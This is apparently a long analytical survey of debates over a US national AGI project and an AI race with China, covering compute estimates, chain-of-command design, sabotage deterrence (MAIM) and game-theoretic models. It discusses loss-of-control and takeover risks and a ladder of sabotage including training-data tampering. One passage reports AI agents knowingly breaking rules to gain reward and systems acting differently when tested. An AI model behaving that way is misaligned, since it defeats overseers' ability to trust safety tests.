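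On 24 November 2025, Trump issued an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), that places America "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". On the same day, the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) named the Apollo programme as the inspiration instead.

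The order created the American Science and Security Platform, which the energy secretary runs. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, so that researchers can train AI models for particular sciences and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and critical materials. If funding was available, he had until 21 August 2026 to "seek to demonstrate" that the platform could work on at least one of them. Scientific American pointed out that the order had no defined budget and came after large cuts to federal research grants.

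The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) states that the purpose is to "double the productivity and impact" of American science. While the Manhattan Project had one product, and its leaders could tell whether they had made it, the Genesis Mission has a list of challenges that the secretary revises every year. It also invites universities and companies to take part and allows collaboration with other countries, which would be odd if the government were trying to guard a decisive weapon.

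The mission could still speed up AGI indirectly, since agents that automate physics research might help automate AI research. But it does not merge the AI companies, take control of their models or give anyone the job of building AGI before China does. People who cite it as proof that the American AGI project has begun rely on the comparison in its first section and ignore the instructions that follow.

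### How much computing power a project could gather

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to work out what a national project could do, without recommending or predicting one. They assumed that the government would start the project, that it would pool the private sector's computing power, and that investment would reach a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

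Their answer was a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations (single steps of arithmetic) by the end of 2027. That would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and 500 times that of the largest model when they wrote.

They reached it by two routes. The first starts from Apollo's peak share of GDP, 0.8 per cent, which is about $244 billion a year today. They assume that:

- the project spends that much for three years, 80 per cent of it on hardware;
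- each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power every year;
- the training run lasts 100 days and uses 40 per cent of the chips' capacity;
- the chips use less precise arithmetic, which doubles their speed.

This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's chip sales to American companies and assumes that one project gets most of the chips. That gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and around 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The headline figure lies between these two estimates.

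In their view, electricity would not be an obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, much as the Manhattan Project used its own top priority rating.

The first route bases its budget on Apollo's share of GDP. The Manhattan Project peaked at half that share, which by the same calculation would buy about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, still nearly 3,000 times GPT-4's total. Private spending now exceeds both budgets. La Nación's estimate implies that the AI industry spends about $690 billion a year, nearly three times the Apollo figure. Much of that money pays for serving customers, and it is spread across many companies, but a government would no longer be adding money that the industry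 could not raise itself.

A government could pool existing computing power. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, and would bring progress forward by about a year. With extra investment as well, they estimate a gain of around two years. They warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one. Their estimate also covers only what goes into a model, and nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce AGI.

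### Who would own it, pay for it and command it

Harris and Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, addressed the organisational questions that the Commission had left open. Their partly redacted report, published in April 2025, drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers.

Harris and Harris concluded that if one department were to own the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day, because AI moves too fast. Harris and Harris therefore give the department much less authority than Groves had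 over the Manhattan Project. It would oversee security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while the private laboratories did the building.

Harris and Harris favor the same partnership for financial reasons. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and a secure project would cost significantly more each year. They would therefore let private investors keep funding the work in return for profits from any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for the security, control and oversight that investors neglect. Congress might pay for everything after a sufficiently alarming demonstration of AI's power, they write, but by then it would probably be too late to build a secure project. Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on this kind of late response.

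Harris and Harris are also less confident than Aschenbrenner about American institutions. He trusts the constitutional system because it has lasted, but they think its checks "weren't built to handle" so much power in so few hands. A political appointee on a four-year term who oversaw the project could end up more powerful than any leader in history. Secrecy makes this worse by keeping the group in control small.

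Their solution starts from the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which has to balance speed, security and democratic accountability. They would work out in advance which decisions an operator could make quickly and which would need approval from someone answerable to voters. Several people might have to approve a major decision independently. Overseers would talk directly to the researchers instead of relying on their managers, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and no one could consult a highly persuasive AI alone. Somebody would also need the power to halt development if security failed or control looked too difficult.

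Harris and Harris acknowledge that the nuclear model has a limit. The operator of a nuclear weapon decides little more than where to aim and whether to launch, but people can ask a superintelligence for almost anything. Although a rule about who may launch is fairly easy to write, a rule about acceptable requests would have to cover ones that nobody has thought of yet, and the AI might persuade its operators to break it. Harris and Harris raise most of these issues as questions for the project's designers, and they admit that nobody has experience designing oversight for anything like this.

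Their strategy is to first delay China's progress, including through offensive operations, and secure the American laboratories. They would push toward superintelligence only after that, because until the laboratories are secure, faster American progress helps China at least as much as it helps the United States. They also want to keep the option of not building superintelligence at all if nobody can control it. They rule out cooperation with China for now because neither side could yet verify that the other was keeping its promises.

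Supporters of a national project accept that it would use too much electricity to hide, and that China would respond by speeding up its own work and trying to sabotage the American effort. They argue that China is already doing about as much as it can. If they are wrong, the project would give China a new reason to race.

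## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence first because he thinks the winner could dominate every other country. Some critics accept that premise and argue that it is a reason not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) begins by assuming that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. The case for racing needs both assumptions, because there must be an advantage to win and a rival that understands it well enough to compete for it.

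The military assumption is demanding. If AI improved armies gradually, other states could keep up by building their own AI. So superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from striking back, because otherwise the loser could threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

Suppose the United States is close to building such a system. China then expects to lose its nuclear deterrent, and it has a strong reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and gamble that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

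- China does not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- The United States hides how close it is. This is unlikely to work, because China could watch the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to wait. But then the race is very close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

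The last possibility is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who wants a comfortable American lead so that the United States can spend part of it on safety. But a comfortable lead would also give China the most reason to attack. Better security would keep China from erasing the lead by stealing American models, but it would also make force more attractive.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would be as militarily powerful as the case for racing assumes, the danger of losing control of it is greater, though they do not estimate how likely that loss is. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. And one state could pull that far ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to test whether the methods that controlled the last system still work on the next.

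Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, for example, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less about safety at every level. Racing also makes tests for dangerous behaviour much less useful, because a failed test helps only if the developer is willing to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that more capable AI might help with safety research, as supporters of racing can reply, but some of the dangers call for laws and for political agreements between rivals, which better AI cannot speed up nearly as much.

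Even a superintelligence that obeys its owners could destroy the democracy that built it. The few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. Harris and Harris share this worry and want to design a chain of command that would contain the danger. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any checks could hold against so much power, and they expect a race to produce worse checks because the designers would work quickly and in secret. Aschenbrenner wants America to win partly because he trusts its constitution, so a victory that ended constitutional government would defeat his purpose.

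### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A supporter of racing could accept all this and still see no way out. If neither country can trust the other to hold back, both will race even though both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the racing view with payoffs like these, where higher numbers are better:

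| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| United States races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by racing. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

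Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race turn it into a trust dilemma:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Here the best choice depends on what the other side does. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing too and nothing by holding back. Each country therefore has reason to hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. (These payoffs assume that the paper's table lists the column player's payoff first, since the table makes sense only in that order.)

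Nobody measured these payoffs, but they show how sure the United States would need to be that China would hold back. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, the United States would need to be more than 50 per cent sure. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect checks on an agreement could be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust helps, because racing is better even when the other side is certain to hold back.

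The two games differ mainly in what a country gets by racing alone. To reflect the risks of a race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. But the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since each side would get 4 by racing alone. To reject that model, a critic has to show that racing alone would be worse for a country than mutual restraint.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing would be self-defeating even if only one country did it, because that country would still risk attack, loss of control and dictatorship. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would bring dominance. A country with very advanced AI might dominate one that had only today's systems, but not one that was a step or two behind. If dominance takes a lead of fifteen steps and the rivals are never more than two apart, none of them achieves it.

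A government that fears superintelligence as much as Katzke and Futerman do would be in a trust dilemma. A government confident of controlling it might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, and would then have a reason to cheat. One such government is enough to start a race, so restraint requires both governments to understand the danger and each to believe that the other does.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational state could still choose to build superintelligence. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it builds, and accepts a one-in-ten risk to human survival. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

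The Manhattan Project's scientists had a much lower tolerance for this kind of risk. They worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Arthur Compton told Oppenheimer that anything above three chances in a million was too much, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. The United States in the example accepts a risk more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race would do the same if the alternative was falling behind.

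### Sabotage as a deterrent

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta), argues that fear of sabotage is more likely to restrain governments than a voluntary halt, because armies want the very abilities a halt would forbid. Rivals would be at the mercy of a country that built and controlled a superintelligence, and they would also be in danger if that country lost control of it. They therefore have good reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

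A national project would be an obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one as a desert compound, full of AI chips, that satellites could easily see and missiles could hit. Many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this plan to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, although the compound is much closer to Aschenbrenner's proposal than to anything the Commission requested.

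They expect a rival to work its way up a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished AI disappoints. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so the developers may never realise what happened.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centres' cooling or power.
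4. Missiles or other weapons hit the data centres or their power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A government could try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs would also have years to interfere before the site opened.

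This kind of sabotage has precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work during the Second World War. These cases show that states will attack a programme they fear. They are weaker evidence about the United States and China, because neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons to respond with.

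MAIM is supposed to deter governments because they have little reason to start a project they expect others to wreck. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists, but that governments have to manage it to avoid war. They recommend that governments tell one another which actions would provoke which response, and build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also recommend that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff would last some years, until states found a safer arrangement.

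This proposal is also a forecast, which Delaney summarises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as a claim that countries will use force to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an example of the hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

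Deterrence fails if nobody notices the project in time. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis worries about what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next AI systems. He argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react.

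In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If those projections are wrong, governments could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier limit. They also point out that security at most AI companies is very lax, so a well-resourced state can obtain the companies' information.

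Much depends on security staying that lax. Satellites can find a large data centre, but the same chips can serve customers one week and automate AI research the next. A rival needs to know what the chips are doing, which takes spies or inspectors inside.

Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line, and that MAIM has no line as clear. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would be clear enough, though they concede that "AGI" would be too vague to serve as a trigger. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

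The comparison with cyberattacks is not very reassuring, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a recursion would happen inside a company's computers and might not begin on any particular day. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI only assists, but companies are moving gradually from assisted to autonomous research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI systems were increasingly able to build their successors. A rival would have to know how much human involvement remained and decide how much was too little.

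The most worrying objection is that MAIM could start the war it aims to prevent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself. They argue that states will be tempted to attack a project that could end their independence, with or without a theory of deterrence, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least makes their actions easier to interpret. This reply works if governments would consider sabotage anyway, but if many would not, a doctrine that calls it normal and justified makes attacks more likely.

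Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A government would lose its project whether it gave it up or rivals destroyed it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined government would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They think few governments would go ahead under those conditions. That depends on how reliable sabotage is, because even a small chance of evading it could look worthwhile if the prize is world domination.

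### When governments do not see the danger

The most recent of these arguments is from October 2026. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three ways racing could harm a country: a rival might win, the race might cause a war, or everyone might lose control of AI. They regard defeat and war as familiar from earlier arms races and loss of control as new.

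If China is not racing to superintelligence and an American project prompts it to start, the project creates a chance of a Chinese victory that did not exist before. This risk of simple defeat is easy to overlook because people who want the United States to race usually compare an American victory with a Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing, and they fear that American talk of a race will persuade it to start.

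They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that racing would lead to a preventive war, because they do not assume that governments are well informed. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. This is also a reason to doubt that MAIM already exists, since a threat cannot deter governments that have not thought of it.

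A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't start a war over it, but it also won't take precautions against losing control of it. That complacency could end suddenly. Rendall and colleagues think a government that saw its rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A race could also turn the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

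Critics of racing also have evidence that was not available in 2024. They cite the reports on OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face as a case of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to obtain a reward. Some leading systems can also detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. This evidence makes it harder to assume that a developer in a hurry could rely on its own safety tests, though it doesn't show that people would lose control of a superintelligence.

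Rendall and colleagues consider Aschenbrenner's plan weak even if the technology works as he expects. For it to succeed, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without China attacking first. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or overthrow its government with tolerable losses. The United States would also have to care about safety once it had won, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

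Their main suggestion, sharing safety research, does not require either side to trust the other. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so any country that finds a way to make AI safer has a reason to share it. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Countries could share AI safety methods in the same way, at least those that do not also make a rival's AI more powerful. A government would be more reluctant to share a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably, because it may also be useful to an army.

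### A mathematical model of cutting corners

Several of these arguments assume that competitors will neglect safety to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why they might, and of what makes the problem better or worse.

Each team in the model has a capability level *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

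A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going below *s* − 0.3, and its own AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − 0.3. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. So accepting defeat is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The follower has no reason to gamble as long as

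*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − 0.3, which is the same as *s* ≤ 0.3/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. An enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 per cent chance. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 with an enmity of 0.5, the follower would overtake it, because the follower would expect a payoff of almost 0.5 from gambling and only 0.4 from accepting defeat.

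Both sides of the argument over racing can find support in this formula. A larger lead makes disaster less likely, which is why Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to stay well ahead. Doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the risk as much as halving the enmity. But measures that widen a lead can also make the other side more hostile. If a national project doubled the American lead in this way but also made China twice as hostile, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would stay at 40 per cent.

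The most surprising result concerns what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They think this resembles real AI research, where a group knows its staff and money but not how difficult AI will be to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows everyone's.

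Capabilities in the model are random numbers between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
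|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that information expects only a modest average benefit from taking a little more risk. If it knows its rival is just behind or just ahead, it also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

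If teams also know their rivals' capability, the risk can rise or fall. When each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, even two very capable teams will gamble if they are closely matched. But in the last row, where enmity and μ are both low, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge, because a team that can see it has a clear lead can be careful and still win.

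Adding competitors usually increases the danger. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 42 to 67 per cent when all capabilities are public. This supports Aschenbrenner's wish to merge the American companies.

The information result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that cutting safety always makes a team faster, which would not be true if careful testing also helped the team build a better system. It also assumes that one team takes the whole prize, that each team is good at working out what the others will do, and that the teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

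That omission matters for Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which each country needs to know whether the other is holding back. Their argument is compatible with the model, because learning how strong a rival is can tempt a country to gamble, while learning that the rival is keeping its promise can reassure it. But an inspector who counts a rival's chips to verify an agreement also learns how close the race would be if the agreement broke down.

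## The case that building it is a choice

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses how careful to be, but no team can choose not to build. People who reject the inevitability argument think this leaves out the most important decision. They disagree about how close the technology is. Some doubt that AGI is near and think companies call it inevitable because the claim is good for business. Others think superintelligence may be only a few years away and want governments to stop companies from building it.

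### Who gains from calling AGI inevitable

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" in a 2025 chapter, because people describe AGI so vaguely and expect so much of it that every other way of solving a problem looks small. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the ground that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change. By this reasoning, the world should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of fixing the climate. AI Now objects that people who promised quick technical fixes in the past at least had to explain how their technology would work.

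The claim also lets decision-makers avoid responsibility. If another company will build AGI whenever one declines, no company's decision seems to matter, and AI Now thinks governments get an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing AI harms their citizens. It also accuses the Biden and Trump administrations of using public investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate to push American companies ahead. These complaints are compatible, because a government that believes AGI is coming anyway can see rules as pointless and still spend money to get it first. People with practical knowledge lose influence too. Nurses, for instance, have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, but people who talk about AGI transforming all work treat workers as having no say in the change.

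Developers have made progress largely by using more data and computing power, which is expensive, and AI Now argues that the promise that AGI is near keeps investors paying. Most of the benefit goes to the few companies that already controlled the data and the computers. AI Now compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on that programme, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, but the programme failed to meet its goals.

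AI Now bases its doubts about AGI partly on a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025. In the survey, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is evidence against the claim that AGI will arrive soon, though it concerns only one route to AGI and predates the systems of 2026. AI Now also complained that companies measured progress with narrow, closed-ended test questions, but that criticism is harder to apply to the mathematical proof that prompted Wang's posts in November 2026. The technical doubts have therefore weakened since 2025, but the account of how companies use talk of AGI has not, because they could use a true prediction in the same way.

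AI Now also argues that people who warn that AI could cause human extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea that the United States must keep such systems from China. This criticism applies to most people who want to stop superintelligence.

### Slowing down as an ordinary decision

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued for restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. She had noticed that people who feared extinction from AI rarely considered slowing it down. They thought coordinating so many people was absurdly ambitious, although some of them had spent years trying to design a morally perfect superintelligence. Grace had no strong view on any particular measure, but she thought the first guess about whether to try slowing some AI research should be a strong "probably".

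She mainly argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also lists valuable technologies that societies have deliberately slowed, such as human cloning and nuclear energy. She suspects that people who worry about AI treat any economic force above zero as unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay. That reasoning goes from "AGI will arrive eventually" to "nothing anyone does will matter".

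Grace also doubts that developers are in an arms race. In her version of one, building weapons costs a player one unit, and a player who builds more than the other takes the other's ten units of wealth. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both players build. She then changes the rules so that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose everything. On average, a player can then expect:

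| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

Now the best choice is to copy the rival, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described two years later. If building were certain to destroy everyone, a case Grace calls "the suicide race", a player would have no reason to build even if the rival did.

Under the same rules, if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, each player should build regardless of what the other does. Between 45 and 90 per cent, each should copy the other, and above 90 per cent neither should build. Grace made these numbers up, and she points out that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls from 45 per cent to about 8, so even a modest danger is reason enough not to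 go first.

The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent however bad the disaster is, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger the first has created. So the replaceability argument holds for anyone whose rival is already building. It fails if a second builder makes the first one hurry, a possibility the game leaves out.

In a more detailed model, Grace imagines a rival who spends nothing on safety but benefits from half of the other side's safety work. Even when an unsafe AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the other side can do best by working entirely on safety and letting the rival win. Grace thinks these models "probably aren't very good", but she trusts them more than the intuition that a race always calls for speed.

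She also argues that people can coordinate without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to. Similarly, if powerful AI would be a disaster for whoever built it, good information might be enough to keep people from building it. This would work on developers who came to believe AGI would be a disaster for them, but those who expect it to make them rich would need stronger reasons not to build it.

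### Tegmark and Aguirre

On 20 November 2024, the day after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, Tegmark (2024) called an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. He argues that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and developers in a race would have no time to find out, so the country that finished first would win nothing. Tegmark calls the contest a "hopium war" because it is based on the false hope that the winner will be in control.

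Tegmark quotes Hinton in support, but Hinton puts the danger lower than he does, giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams. In Grace's game with its original numbers, players facing that risk should race. If extinction instead counts as a loss of 100 units, they should not go first. So "suicide race" can be a fair description even when disaster is unlikely, if extinction is bad enough compared with losing to a rival. Tegmark also accuses the Commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. Its recommendation did not explain how anyone would control AGI, which is a serious omission, but not fraud.

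Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, explains how a society might choose otherwise. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, writes that superintelligence is approaching rapidly "on our current path, but is far from inevitable". He does consider it inevitable that AI itself will win if the race continues, because it would be a faster and cheaper alternative to people and would eventually control civilisation.

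He defines AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let companies build very capable systems, which he calls Tool AI, as long as no system combines all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people. For example, he would allow an AI that was brilliant at designing drugs if it did little else or a person supervised it closely.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that the largest models need. They could require developers to report their computing power and could cap how much they use, both to train a model and to run it. A developer that combined the three properties anyway would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if nobody could prove negligence. He allows that humanity might choose to build more powerful systems later, once it knows how to do so safely.

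A fixed cap would weaken over time. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms increased what developers could do with the same computing power about 3.2 times each year. If that continued, in two years a developer could do under the cap what takes ten times as much computing power today, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Aguirre himself thinks the main thing missing is political will, which he expects to come, if it comes in time, from people realising what companies are doing.

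### Wang's posts of November 2026

Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory. On 22 November 2026 he posted a warning that superintelligence is near, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's laboratory designed the atomic bomb. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him as saying that many physicists would call the bomb "a homework problem" by comparison.

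Wang reasoned that AI research takes less intellect than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so the models will be clever enough to automate it and improve themselves. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reproduces passages in which Wang writes that what AI still lacks is specialist know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. He then criticised "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry", the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and safety is the only problem left to solve.

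Wang's evidence is impressive but does not fully support his conclusion. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that the proof has passed several important computer checks and that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. But Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, notes that Alpöge wrote that he had guided Claude through the proof. And if experiments are the slow part of AI research, a cleverer model will not speed it up as much as Wang expects.

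Wang wanted the whole industry to leave the "default path" but did not describe another one. Jon Favreau, once a speechwriter for President Obama, responded that elected officials should do everything possible to stop AI companies from handing control of humanity to machines. Wang replied on 23 November that "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders mattered more than ever. As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to delay its model Muse for months and Meta's role in the SI Accords, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked every AI company, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of its computing power to serving people and customers instead of to recursive self-improvement.

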